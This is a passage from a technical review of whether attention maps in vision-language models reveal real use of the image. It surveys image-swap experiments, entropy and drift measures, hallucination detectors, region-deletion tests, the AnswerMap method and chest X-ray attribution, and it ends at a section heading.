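In the main task, Qwen2.5-VL-32B receives a picture with coloured shapes in its four quarters. The first question asks, for example, which quarter holds the only red triangle, and the second asks how many blue objects that quarter contains. The experimenters supplied the first reply. When it gave only the correct quarter, blocking the image during the second answer lowered accuracy. When it also listed the colours and shapes of the objects there, blocking the image barely lowered accuracy. A reply of the same length that listed only the shapes did not have this effect, so the relevant content of the text, rather than its length, let the model answer without the image.

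The same held for text that the model wrote itself. Blocking the image just before the model named the first relevant colour lowered accuracy by 16.7 points, but blocking it after the text contained enough to determine the count did not lower accuracy. Position in the response could not explain the difference. When the image was blocked at token 64, all 42 correct answers stayed correct among responses that had already stated the colours. Among responses that had stated nothing useful, the number of correct answers fell from 27 to 23, and from 62 to 29 if the question tokens had had no access to the image either.

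In the experiment that exchanged image content, answers followed the new picture only at the earlier stage. Two controls support this result. Inserting the original picture's own keys and values reproduced the same text, token for token, in every case checked, and recolouring an irrelevant object lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

Still, by the later stage of the response, the model may have settled on its answer for other reasons. Osaka and colleagues established the timing only for one model and artificial scenes. They did confirm on ordinary photographs that blocking the image during the answer harms step-by-step reasoning but not immediate answers.

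### Swapped images that go unnoticed

Relying on written notes is sensible as long as the notes are right. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when they are wrong and only the image can correct them. The study uses 800 pairs of nearly identical pictures for which the same question has different answers. After a model reasons about one picture, the experimenters replace it with the other, add a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's reasoning, and let the model continue. In a second version, the user asks the model to check the image in a new turn.

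| Model | Ordinary question, no swap (%) | Swap, model's own "let me check" (%) | Swap, user's request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 69.1 | 46.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 76.0 | 36.6 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 81.1 | 61.3 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 88.8 | 34.1 | 85.4 |

All 15 models tested lost 18 to 60 points of accuracy after the swap. The "Thinking" versions, which reason at length, lost more than their "Instruct" counterparts. The loss also grew when the experimenters kept more of the earlier reasoning. The inserted sentence did not cause the loss, since accuracy was about the same or lower when they made the swap where the model had written such a phrase itself.

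This is neglect in the full sense, because the new picture was available, the right answer depended on it, and the models could answer questions about either picture when shown it alone. Redundancy can't explain the result, because every image token now came from the new picture. Users don't normally swap images mid-answer, so the size of the loss doesn't show how often neglect makes ordinary answers wrong. But it does suggest that a model that misreads a picture at first will often fail to correct the mistake after announcing a second look.

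Shi and colleagues blame insufficient attention to the image. In one layer of Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking, the share of attention on the image roughly doubled after the model's own announcement but rose 3.6-fold after the user's request. Doubling the attention weights on the image tokens after the announcement raised accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%, so insufficient attention was part of the problem.

The level of attention to image tokens can't fully explain the difference in accuracy between the two conditions. In Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking, the share of attention on image tokens was 18% higher after the user's request than after the model's own announcement in one measured layer, and practically equal in another. Yet accuracy was 85.4% in one condition and 34.1% in the other. A new user turn may also change how much weight the model gives to its earlier conclusions.

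### When low attention is a sign of neglect

Low attention to image tokens is most suspicious when an answer first needs a detail from the image. For example, a model may need to add up the bars in a chart. Once it has written down each bar's value, it can compute the sum without the image, so an image attention share near zero is not a concern. If the share is equally low when the model first writes a bar's value, that value may be a guess from the language prior, or it may come from question tokens that picked up information from the chart earlier. The attention share can't distinguish between these two cases.

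An auditor can test whether the model neglected the image by redrawing the bar at a different height and rerunning the model from the start. If the stated value changes to match the new height, the model used the image, even if it gave the image little attention. If the value stays the same, but the model reads the new bar correctly when asked only to do that, it neglected the image. A model with high attention to the image needs the same test, since Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking mostly missed the swap even after its attention to the image had risen.

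## Whether attention patterns predict correct answers

Changing the picture and rerunning the model shows whether an answer depended on the image, but doing this for every answer a product gives is impractical. A check that takes less compute would use the attention weights from the original run to flag the answers most likely to be wrong. People already do this informally when they trust an answer more because its attention heat map has one sharp bright spot. The check can work only if attention differs between right and wrong answers.

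### How concentrated the attention is

Mann and colleagues tested this habit in May 2026 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B and PaliGemma-3B. They described each attention map with two numbers. One is its entropy, which measures how widely the attention spreads. If $m_j$ is the share of the image's attention that falls on patch $j$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_j m_j \log m_j$$

In LLaVA-1.5, the entropy of attention over the 576 image patches is 0 when one patch gets all the attention and 6.36 when every patch gets the same amount. Kang and colleagues used a different entropy, calculated over clusters of patches, to select localisation heads. The other measure, the component count, is the number of separate clusters formed by the patches that hold the top 30% of the attention, minus one, so a map with a single bright area scores 0.

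Mann and colleagues found almost no linear relationship between correctness and either entropy or the component count, although both should be lower for correct answers if people are right to trust sharp maps. The researchers pooled 3,090 items: 1,000 adversarial POPE questions, 2,000 questions about counting and spatial relations, and 90 open-ended ones. They scored each answer 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The correlation with these scores was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for the component count. The 95% confidence interval for entropy ran from −0.047 to 0.024. Even at −0.047, entropy would account for only about 0.2% of the variation in correctness, so the sample was large enough to rule out a useful linear relationship between the two.

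On the POPE questions alone, the two numbers separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.501 and 0.505 in the three models. This separate result matters because pooling question types could have hidden a relationship within one type, since a good map for counting five birds has more bright areas than a good map for finding one dog.

In about 15% of the wrong POPE answers that Mann and colleagues examined, the attention map was tightly focused on the relevant object. In one case, LLaVA-1.5 attended only to a chair but answered "No" to "Is there a chair?" About 22% of correct answers had scattered maps, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as "Is this a rainy day?" Scattered attention is reasonable for such questions, so a rule that treated it as a sign of error would raise false alarms.

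These results are evidence against trusting an attention map because it is sharp. They provide much less evidence about whether to trust a map because it highlights the right region, since neither number depends on location. For example, if one of four image patches gets 70% of the attention and the others get 10% each, the entropy is 0.94 nats whether the 70% is on the dog or the sky.

In one of Mann and colleagues' examples, PaliGemma answered "No" to "Is the dog wearing a collar?" although the dog was wearing one. They describe its attention as sharply focused on the dog. The map's entropy was 0.321, the same as for an even spread over about 1.4 patches. That is very narrow for a dog, and a visual sink could produce such a map. Their method does not remove sinks, so low entropy may partly reflect strong sinks rather than close attention to an object.

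The models tested have 3 to 7 billion parameters, and Mann and colleagues accept that attention may be more closely tied to correctness in larger ones. Their summary also gives an anomalously low accuracy for Qwen2-VL, 28.8%, compared with 67.6% for LLaVA-1.5 and 78.6% for PaliGemma. A footnote explains that the 28.8% covers only counting questions and that Qwen2-VL got 87.4% on POPE. The appendix it refers to describes overconfident miscounting in all three models, such as answering "Four" with 92% confidence for a picture of three baseball players, but doesn't explain why Qwen2-VL did so much worse. If faulty scoring was the cause, it would also have pushed the pooled correlations towards zero.

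### Classifiers trained on attention

A classifier might find information that two summary numbers miss, so Mann and colleagues trained one on 11 features of the attention, including the entropy and component count of each layer. It predicted whether an answer was right with 52% to 55% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

A second classifier was trained on the complete attention maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, or 18,432 numbers per question. It reached an AUROC of 0.725 on POPE, well above the 0.5 expected by chance. Attention therefore carries some information about correctness, but not in a form a person could see in a heat map. A hidden-state probe, a classifier trained on the model's internal vectors at one layer, reached 0.956.

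| Predictor of a correct POPE answer (AUROC) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | PaliGemma-3B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy and component count of the map | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability the model gave its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Classifier on all layers' maps | 0.725 | not reported | not reported |
| Hidden-state probe, best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |

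Mann and colleagues conclude that monitoring systems should use hidden states, or agreement among repeated answers, instead of heat maps. When all ten sampled answers agreed, the answer was right 90.8% of the time, but sampling takes ten times as much computation.

The gap between the attention classifier's 0.725 and the hidden-state probe's 0.956 is uncertain. The attention classifier was trained on a few hundred questions with 18,432 inputs each, compared with 4,096 for the hidden-state probe, so its score may understate how well attention can predict correct answers. The type of probe also seems to matter a great deal, since a linear probe on the last layer's vector reached only 0.620, below the attention classifier. With a fifth of the 1,000 POPE questions held back for testing, Qwen2-VL's accuracy of 87.4% would leave only about 25 wrong answers in the test set.

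Hidden states have a smaller advantage on other questions. On VQAv2 (general photographs) and TextVQA (text in photographs), the hidden-state probes reached 0.721 to 0.852. For PaliGemma, the probability of the answer predicted correctness better than the probe did on both datasets.

Many of these figures come from a companion paper, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, June 2026). It uses the same 3,090 items and reports the same correlations and main probe results, so it isn't an independent replication. For each of the three models, it also reports a hidden-state score for POPE that matches the score for the 90 open-ended questions to three decimal places, which would be very unlikely if the two were measured separately.

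### Whether attention falls on the evidence

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, measured whether models attend to the part of the image needed for the answer, which entropy does not capture. They used questions for which people had marked this part, called the evidence region.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average image token received less attention than the average text token at every depth, but the balance shifted towards the image in deeper layers. The first layer spread its attention almost evenly over the image, and layers 6 to 11 gave the image little attention with no clear pattern. Layers 16 to 26 concentrated on small regions that matched the marked evidence.

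Liu and colleagues compared layers using an AUROC that ranks patches instead of answers. It is the probability that a random patch in the evidence region gets more attention than a random patch outside it. On 100 questions about text in photographs, LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 0.84 over all 32 layers and 0.92 over its four best (14, 15, 17 and 19). On four sets of test questions, maps from the best layers of six models scored between 0.79 and 0.85, while averages over all layers scored between 0.57 and 0.76.

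Liu and colleagues then separated right answers from wrong ones. In both groups, deep layers gave the evidence much more attention than the rest of the image. They use the phrase "seeing but not believing" for cases where a model attends to the evidence but still answers incorrectly. The errors included refusals, partly correct answers and fabrications. One model attended to the correct part of the picture but connected "Logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two often appear together in text.

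*MLLMs Know Where to Look* also found that attention to the answer's location was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. An auditor therefore can't assume an answer is correct because the attention map highlights the right place. But Liu and colleagues compared average curves, and didn't report how well attention to the evidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Attention could be high in both groups and still help rank answers by how likely they are to be correct.

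In LLaVA-1.5, the four layers that best located the evidence lie in the middle of a stretch of about 28 layers where, Mann and colleagues report, the entropy of the attention maps barely changes after dropping sharply at layer 2. They explain their own findings by inferring from this steady entropy that later maps are a stale record of what the model processed early on. But entropy can stay steady while a map changes, because the region of high attention can move without becoming wider or narrower.

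### Highlighting the evidence

If the maps locate evidence that the model fails to use, pointing it out might correct some answers. Liu and colleagues tested this with Visual Evidence Augmentation, which needs no training beyond a single calibration on about 100 marked examples to find the best tenth of the layers. For each new question, a program averages the maps of those layers. It evens out any patch more than ten times as bright as all its neighbours, which would also remove an isolated visual sink, and smooths the result. It then darkens the rest of the picture. If $e$ is the smoothed attention at a pixel, scaled from 0 to 1, the new brightness is

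$$\text{new} = \big(0.5 + 0.5\,e\big) \times \text{old}$$

A pixel that receives no attention keeps half its brightness, and one that receives full attention keeps all of it. The model then answers the question again using the altered image.

The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over four sets of questions about documents, receipts, infographics and text in photographs.

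| Model | Original picture | Highlighted picture | Model that supplied the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 38.5 | 49.6 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 49.4 | 54.1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.3 | 83.2 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 79.3 | 82.9 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.4 | 78.4 | itself |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 69.3 | 75.8 | itself |
| Gemma-3-4B | 56.6 | 61.2 | itself |
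| Gemma-3-27B | 69.3 | 75.3 | itself |

Extracting attention from LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 used too much memory, so Liu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-7B's maps for both families, as the last column shows. The largest gain, 11.1 points for LLaVA-NeXT, therefore shows that a weaker model benefits from a stronger model's map. It isn't evidence that LLaVA-NeXT had attended to the right region and failed to use it. The four models that used their own maps gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points. Darkening a picture adds no detail, unlike enlarging a crop, so these models could evidently get more from the original pixels than they did at first.

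The highlighting may not explain all of the improvement, though. The prompt for the second run also told the model to use only words from the picture, especially those in the highlighted region. Since the scoring required an exact match and the answers were mostly text in the image, this instruction could have raised accuracy on its own. A separate test that only asked models to focus on the relevant visual evidence changed scores by less than a point, but it didn't include the instruction to use words from the picture. A better control would have combined the full instruction with a highlight in a random place. Two other methods of masking the less relevant parts of the picture produced smaller average gains, which suggests that the quality of the map mattered at least somewhat.

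### Evidence that is present but not used

A model can attend to the right place and still answer incorrectly, either because the needed detail never reached it or because it failed to use that detail. *SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar distinction. In this benchmark, a model has to reason about the differences within 3,000 pairs of nearly identical photographs, in which an object changes colour, moves or disappears.

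Lv and colleagues use attention maps to identify two types of failure. In perceptual blindness, the changed region gets almost no attention and the model guesses. In perception–reasoning dissociation, the model attends to the changed region but describes the change incorrectly. Checking where the model attends could catch the first kind of error but would miss the second. Lv and colleagues illustrate both with examples but don't count them, so we can't tell from the benchmark how many errors such a check would find.

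Their scores for 12 models do show that noticing a change is much easier than reasoning about it correctly. GLM-4.5V detected that something had changed in 92.5% of pairs with several differences, but scored only 58.3% on whether its reasoning matched the actual changes. Models also contradicted themselves when asked separately whether two pictures were the same and whether they were different. GPT-4o did so for 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so for 23.0% of the easy pairs and 12.2% of the hard ones.

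Lv and colleagues also compared how each layer's attention and feed-forward steps change a token's vector. The attention step was similar in faithful and unfaithful responses, but the feed-forward step changed the vectors more in unfaithful ones. This is consistent with Mann and colleagues' finding that feed-forward networks supplied 48% to 82% of the growth in the correct answer's lead over other answers at the layer where the image's influence peaked. If much of the difference between a right and a wrong answer arises after attention has transferred the image content, attention weights can't reflect it.

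In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguished between models failing to perceive visual information and failing to use it, without measuring attention. Three small models scored close to zero on pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs. The researchers then trained an image generator to redraw pictures from the image tokens' vectors in each model's last layer, using only ordinary photographs for training so that it could not have learned to draw extra legs. Two people counted the legs in the redrawn pictures and found the altered number in 93.4% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 97.8% for both Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B.

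The image tokens had therefore preserved the unusual number of legs. No later layer attends to the last layer's vectors, but any information they hold about the picture must also have been present in earlier layers. Li and colleagues conclude that the models fail to use the evidence. That conclusion may be too broad, because a generator can redraw each of the five legs without counting them. The model may be unable to count the legs even when it relies fully on the image.

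Another part of their study supports the conclusion better. Models sometimes made the opposite mistake and reported what the picture showed when told to ignore it. Asked for the usual colour of a watermelon's rind, one model answered red, the colour in the altered image, so poor perception can't explain the mistake. Li and colleagues also found a single direction in the models' internal vectors that shifts answers between the picture and prior knowledge. Moving the vectors along it gave better control over which one a model followed.

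Two other studies reach similar conclusions about simple attributes. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, compared ten models on images that conflict with prior knowledge, such as a blue banana. Models that answered "yellow" encoded the visual evidence as strongly as those that answered "blue". Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how many errors about colour, material and shape occur even though the image tokens contain the right answer. They projected the tokens inside the object's bounding box onto the model's vocabulary and tested whether the correct word ranked above the alternatives. It did in 84.4% of errors in LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Correcting for the test's own mistakes lowered these figures to 77.5% and 61.0%. The correction assumes that highlighting or blurring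 the object gives cautious estimates of how often the test is wrong.

If most errors occur even though the visual evidence is available to the model, a map of where attention falls will be a weak guide to correctness. Failures to perceive may be more common for small print or distant objects, where the encoder loses more detail.

### Detectors that use attention

Some methods do predict errors from attention fairly well. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, measure how much the map changes from one layer to the next. If $A_i(j)$ is patch $j$'s share of the image attention in layer $i$, the drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

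$$K_i = \sum_j A_i(j)\,\log\frac{A_i(j)}{A_{i-1}(j)}$$

If the 70% share of attention in the earlier four-patch picture moves from the dog to the sky between two layers, Mann and colleagues' measures stay the same, because both layers have an entropy of 0.94 and one bright area. The drift, however, is 1.17, compared with 0 for an unchanged map.

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers, which gives 31 drift values for each object it names. Wen and colleagues add a second signal by masking part of the image. They take the attention map just before the largest drift, grey out the 30% of the image that received the most attention, and record how far the probability of the object's name falls. A small classifier combines the drift values with the probabilities before and after masking.

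The table gives the AUROC for detecting objects in a model's caption that weren't in the photograph, and for detecting wrong answers on POPE.

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL-2.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions: image attention share | 0.809 | 0.742 | 0.825 |
| Captions: drift alone | 0.857 | 0.803 | 0.863 |
| Captions: masking alone | 0.728 | 0.661 | 0.578 |
| Captions: drift and masking | 0.874 | 0.826 | 0.871 |
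| Captions: uncertainty about the next token | 0.726 | 0.654 | 0.624 |
| POPE: image attention share | 0.702 | 0.701 | 0.625 |
| POPE: drift and masking | 0.814 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| POPE: uncertainty about the next token | 0.811 | 0.808 | 0.832 |

On captions, both the image attention share and the drift were much better predictors than the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, a measure of its uncertainty. On POPE, the full method was no better than entropy overall, and the share was worse. Attention may be more informative in captions because the model has to take each object from the image as it writes. Word position could also contribute to the difference. The image attention share falls as a response gets longer, so if invented objects tend to come late in captions, a detector may partly be responding to a word's position.

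The drift signal is hard for a person to use. Invented objects had larger drifts on average in layers 8 to 16 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But in LLaVA-1.5-7B, using only the largest drift instead of the full sequence lowered the AUROC from 0.880 to 0.727. The detector also needs labelled examples and works less well on unfamiliar data. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it scored 0.814 on POPE after training on POPE, but 0.748 after training on a different set of photographs.

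Mann and colleagues' baseline, uncertainty about the next token, predicted correct answers no better than chance for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, with an AUROC of 0.502. Wen and colleagues got 0.811 for the same model. Different POPE questions may explain some of this gap, but a result at chance suggests that the two groups calculated the uncertainty or scored the answers differently.

### An experiment that would compare the predictors

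Most of these findings are compatible because they concern different properties of attention: how concentrated it is, where it falls, how much of it goes to the image, and how the map changes between layers (drift). Concentration does not predict correct answers on POPE. Image attention share and drift are better predictors, especially on captions. The effect of location on the odds of a correct answer is largely unmeasured. Mann and colleagues' larger classifier could draw on all four properties. It scored 0.725 on POPE, close to the 0.702 that Wen and colleagues got from image attention share alone in the same model, so image attention share may account for much of what the classifier learned.

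Researchers could settle this by computing all four properties from the same runs of the same models. Each question would need a checked label, a marked evidence region and a second version of the image with a different correct answer. After removing visual sinks, they would train the same simple classifier on each property and test on a separate dataset whether it improves on predictions made from the model's next-token uncertainty alone. The test set would need several hundred wrong answers, and researchers would have to report results for counting, reading and naming objects separately.

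The choice of outcome to predict matters as much as the choice of predictor. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) tests whether a low share of attention on the image predicts that a model will follow text that conflicts with the picture. This outcome reflects reliance on the image as well as accuracy. *See, Think, Use* (2026) measures reliance with pairs of altered images. It asks the same question about both images, so that the language prior cancels out, and checks whether the answer follows the objects that the model located in each.

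The comparison should therefore test whether each property predicts that the answer is right, and separately whether it predicts that the answer changes correctly with the picture. Attention to the evidence region might predict only the second. In that case, attention to the right region would be a sign that the model had used the image, but only weak evidence that it had interpreted the image correctly.

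## Whether the attended regions are the evidence the answer needs

The most direct way to check whether an answer depended on the region a model attended to is to remove that region and ask again.

### The region deletion test

In a region deletion test, a researcher runs the model on the intact picture and ranks the patches by attention. A program greys out or blurs the highest-ranked patches, and the model answers the same question about the damaged picture. The researcher then repeats the run after deleting the same amount of the picture at random. If $f$ is the probability of the original answer, $A$ the attended region and $B$ the random one, the map's score on picture $I$ is

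$$f(I \setminus B) - f(I \setminus A)$$

Many studies count changed answers or lost accuracy instead of measuring probabilities, but the comparison is the same.

A drop in accuracy means little without the random control, because grey patches can themselves change a model's answers and a large mask will often cover the evidence by luck. Suppose deleting the most-attended tenth of each picture changes 20% of the answers. If deleting a random tenth changes 18%, the attention map is barely better than chance at locating what the answers depend on. If it changes only 2%, the most-attended regions did contain something the answers depended on. A good control also matches the shape of the deleted region, since one grey block can hide a whole dog, while the same area in scattered squares may leave it recognisable.

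### Why a region can look unnecessary

A region is necessary if the model loses the answer without it, and sufficient if the model can answer from that region alone. The two can come apart. Take an invented picture of two dogs and the question "Is there a dog?":

| What the model sees | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 0.99 |
| The picture without the left dog | 0.97 |
| The picture without the right dog | 0.97 |
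| The picture without either dog | 0.10 |
| Only the left dog | 0.95 |
| Only the right dog | 0.95 |

Deleting either dog alone lowers the answer's score by 0.02, so neither dog looks necessary, although either is enough for the answer. If the model relied on the left dog and the attention map correctly highlighted it, the map would still fail the deletion test. Only deleting both dogs shows that the answer depends on the picture.

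The text can make a region look unnecessary too. Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, consider an idealised model that can answer with full confidence from either the picture or the text. A common deletion score averages the model's confidence while a program removes more and more of the top-ranked patches:

$$\mu_{\text{del}} = \int_0^1 f(I \setminus I_k,\, T)\, dk$$

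Here $I_k$ is the top-ranked share $k$ of the patches and $T$ is the text. A lower score is better, but this model's confidence never falls, so even a perfect map gets the worst score, 1. The reverse test, which adds patches to a blank picture, gives every map, even a random one, a perfect score.

Ky and colleagues illustrate the problem with the question "Is there a tennis racket?" The model's confidence barely fell as a program deleted the image region inside a human-drawn box around the racket. They treat the box as a perfect explanation, but if the model answered from the text, the small drop correctly shows that it didn't need the racket.

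Such cases may be common. *AnswerMap* (2026) reports that Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous*, found that the faithfulness of attention varies by input and that often no single attended region is necessary.

### Masking the most-attended patches

Mann and colleagues found that masking the most-attended 30% of patches lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 11.3 in PaliGemma-3B, and concluded that attention is causally necessary. Neither their paper nor its companion, which gives the same figures, reports how much accuracy drops when a random 30% is masked. Their random controls were for a different experiment, in which they switched off individual neurons.

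A random mask might have lowered the score nearly as much. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 18 points on POPE when Lan and colleagues masked three quarters of each picture. If the loss grew in proportion to the masked area, masking 30% would lower the score by about 7 points. This estimate is rough, because the questions may differ and the loss may not be proportional. But it is close enough to the 8.2-point loss that the result doesn't show that the attended patches mattered more than others.

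*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, 2026) did include a random control and found a far larger effect. The study added a small module, the visual grounder, to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. When the model writes a statement that it needs to check against the image, the grounder attends to the image through its own cross-attention layer and returns 32 vectors, which the model uses as it continues. On V*, the full system answered 83.8% of questions correctly. Masking random regions lowered accuracy to 77.7%, and masking the same number of regions the grounder attended to most lowered it to 36.5%.

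This is strong evidence that the system needed those regions, but the map shows the added module's attention, not the language model's. Training also shaped the map directly, because in the last stage a correct answer received a higher reward if the grounder's map resembled one from a separate vision model. V* also suits a deletion test unusually well, because its questions concern small details that the rest of the photograph can rarely supply.

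### A map built from yes/no questions

*AnswerMap* presents a method of the same name that doesn't use attention at all. A program cuts the picture into $K$ horizontal and $K$ vertical bands, shows the model one band at a time, and asks whether the thing in the query is present. The model's scores for "Yes" and "No" as its first word give a probability for each band. The value of the cell where row $i$ crosses column $j$ is the product of the two probabilities:

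$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\, p_j^{\text{col}}$$

Suppose the probability of "Yes" is 0.9 for the row with the dog, 0.8 for the column with the dog, and 0.05 for every other row and column. The dog's cell gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, the other cells in its row get 0.045, and cells outside both its row and its column get 0.0025. An 8 by 8 map takes 16 runs of the model, compared with 65 for occlusion, an older method that greys out one cell at a time and records how the answer changes.

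Occlusion tests whether each cell is necessary to recognise the object, while the bands test whether part of the picture is sufficient. With two dogs, occlusion would give both a score near zero, while *AnswerMap* would highlight both. If the dogs stood in different rows and columns, *AnswerMap* would also highlight two empty cells, because each shares a row with one dog and a column with the other.

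The method needs only the probabilities of a few words, so it also works on closed models. The experimenters ran it on GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, with the query "a truck number 14 on a snow bank". An 8 by 8 map, which took 16 calls, covered two trucks in the same rows. Multiplying maps from several grids with different band widths took 58 calls and narrowed the result to the right truck. The experimenters didn't run the deletion test on this model, so the example doesn't establish that the map is faithful.

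### Deleting the regions that different maps mark

For the deletion test, the experimenters took questions that Qwen3-VL-4B had answered correctly and greyed out the eight highest-valued cells of each map's 8 by 8 grid. The table shows how often the answer changed on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, and GQA, which asks about objects and relations.

| Map that chose the deleted cells | TextVQA (%) | GQA (%) |
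|---|---|---|
| *AnswerMap* | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Occlusion | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| Chefer and colleagues' relevancy | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| Attention, one middle layer | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Attention, last layer | 18.3 | 4.2 |
| Attention rollout | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Random cells | 8.2 | 4.5 |

*AnswerMap*'s description of attention as failing the test is accurate for GQA, where deleting the attended cells changed the answer no more often than deleting random ones. On TextVQA, however, deleting the attended cells changed the answer more than twice as often, so the attention map contained some information about what the answer depended on, though much less than the best maps. Blurring the cells instead of greying them out gave nearly the same results.

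The arrangement of the cells may explain part of the gap. Because *AnswerMap* multiplies rows by columns, its highest cells tend to form a block, and deleting that block can hide a whole word. The cells with the highest attention may lie far apart. The random controls match the number of deleted cells but not their grouping.

Some answers also changed for reasons other than lost evidence. Deleting *AnswerMap*'s region changed 57.4% of Qwen3-VL-4B's answers to TextVQA questions that needed the picture, but it also changed 22.0% of the answers to questions the model could answer without it. Random deletion changed only 2.4% of the answers in this second group. A grey patch over a shop sign, for example, may lead the model to answer that there is no name, even though it would have guessed the name correctly with no picture.

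On POPE, deleting the map's region reversed 69.5% of hallucinated "yes" answers, compared with 11.2% for random deletion. For correct "yes" answers, the figures were 41.0% and 1.4%. Many hallucinations therefore depended on a particular part of the picture, perhaps something that resembled the missing object. This fits poorly with the experimenters' description of a hallucinated object as having no region in the picture to support it, although the map's peak value separated hallucinated "yes" answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.833.

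*AnswerMap*'s advantage over occlusion looks small in the other models. On TextVQA, its region changed 51.1% of answers in Qwen3-VL-8B, 45.8% in Qwen3-VL-30B and 50.4% in InternVL3.5-8B, and occlusion's results were within one percentage point of these. *AnswerMap* uses about a quarter as many runs as occlusion.

### Agreement with the model's own pointing

The experimenters also asked the model to state an object's position and checked whether each map had a high value there. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the probability that the cell containing the stated point has a higher value than a random cell. On object descriptions from RefCOCOg, *AnswerMap* scored 0.824 for Qwen3-VL-4B with the 8 by 8 grid and 0.853 with two coarser grids. Relevancy scored 0.656 and occlusion 0.649.

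Attention at its "best layer" scored only 0.380, so the point the model output usually received less attention than a random cell. The last layer scored 0.464, so 0.380 is not the best that attention in this model can achieve on the test. The experimenters evidently chose the best layer by some other measure, such as how well the centre of the attention map followed the output point across pictures. That correlation was 0.224 for the chosen layer and −0.036 for the last one.

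*AnswerMap* attributes these scores to attention sinks. Sinks can explain why the point of highest attention misses the object, but they can hardly explain an AUROC this far below 0.5, because AUROC depends only on how the tokens rank. If 5 of 500 image tokens are sinks, they can lower the AUROC by at most 0.01. Most of the ordinary patches must also have received more attention than the object. A preference for the image's edges might contribute to this. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) measured attention on 1,800 image-question pairs in four recent models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, and found it disproportionately concentrated along the image border, whereas objects tend to be near the middle.

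The result also depends on the model. In Qwen3-VL-8B, attention scored 0.634, the highest of any method except *AnswerMap*. But agreement with a stated point tests only localisation, and the experimenters did not report a deletion test of attention in the larger model, so it is unknown whether that model's answers also depended more on the attended regions.

### Chest X-rays with verified regions

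A map can fail a deletion test because it is wrong or because the picture is redundant. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes by first finding cases in which a known region was necessary for the answer.

Xiong and colleagues started with X-rays on which experts had drawn boxes around findings, and asked six models questions of the form "Is there evidence of … in the image?" They kept a case only if the model answered correctly, its answer changed when an image editor removed the finding from the box, and its answer stayed the same when the editor altered everything outside the box. This left 1,880 cases in which the models answered directly. They then compared the boxes with the regions that 11 explanation methods marked.

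Their main measure, the overlap between the marked region and the expert's box, rewards methods that mark too much. On the ImaGenome collection, gradient-weighted attention had an overlap score of 39%, compared with 16% for an attention head. But it contained 99.9% of the expert's box, because it marked practically the entire X-ray. Precision, the share of the marked region that lies inside the expert's box, is more informative. A method that marks everything has a precision equal to the box's share of the picture, which gives a baseline for the others:

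| Precision (%) | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking practically the whole X-ray | 39 | 8 | 23 |
| Attention head | 48 | 11 | 31 |
| Attention rollout | 13 | 2 | 9 |
| Occlusion | 60 | 22 | 44 |
| MedFocus | 65 | 16 | 41 |

The attention head's regions fell inside the verified boxes only 1.2 to 1.4 times as often as the boxes' size alone would predict. Rollout did much worse than the baseline, so it mostly marked parts of the X-ray that the answer did not depend on. Redundancy cannot explain these results, because every retained answer had changed when the finding disappeared. Converting heat maps into boxes may explain some of them, though, since one stray bright spot can move or enlarge a box.

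MedFocus, Xiong and colleagues' own method, blacks out anatomical regions such as the left lung or the heart outline, one at a time and in some combinations, and marks the one whose removal most lowers the probability of the model's answer. It did best on ImaGenome, which also supplied its list of regions. MedFocus and occlusion both have an advantage here because they find regions by altering the image, and Xiong and colleagues chose the reference cases in a similar way.

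### Pixels and tokens are different things to delete

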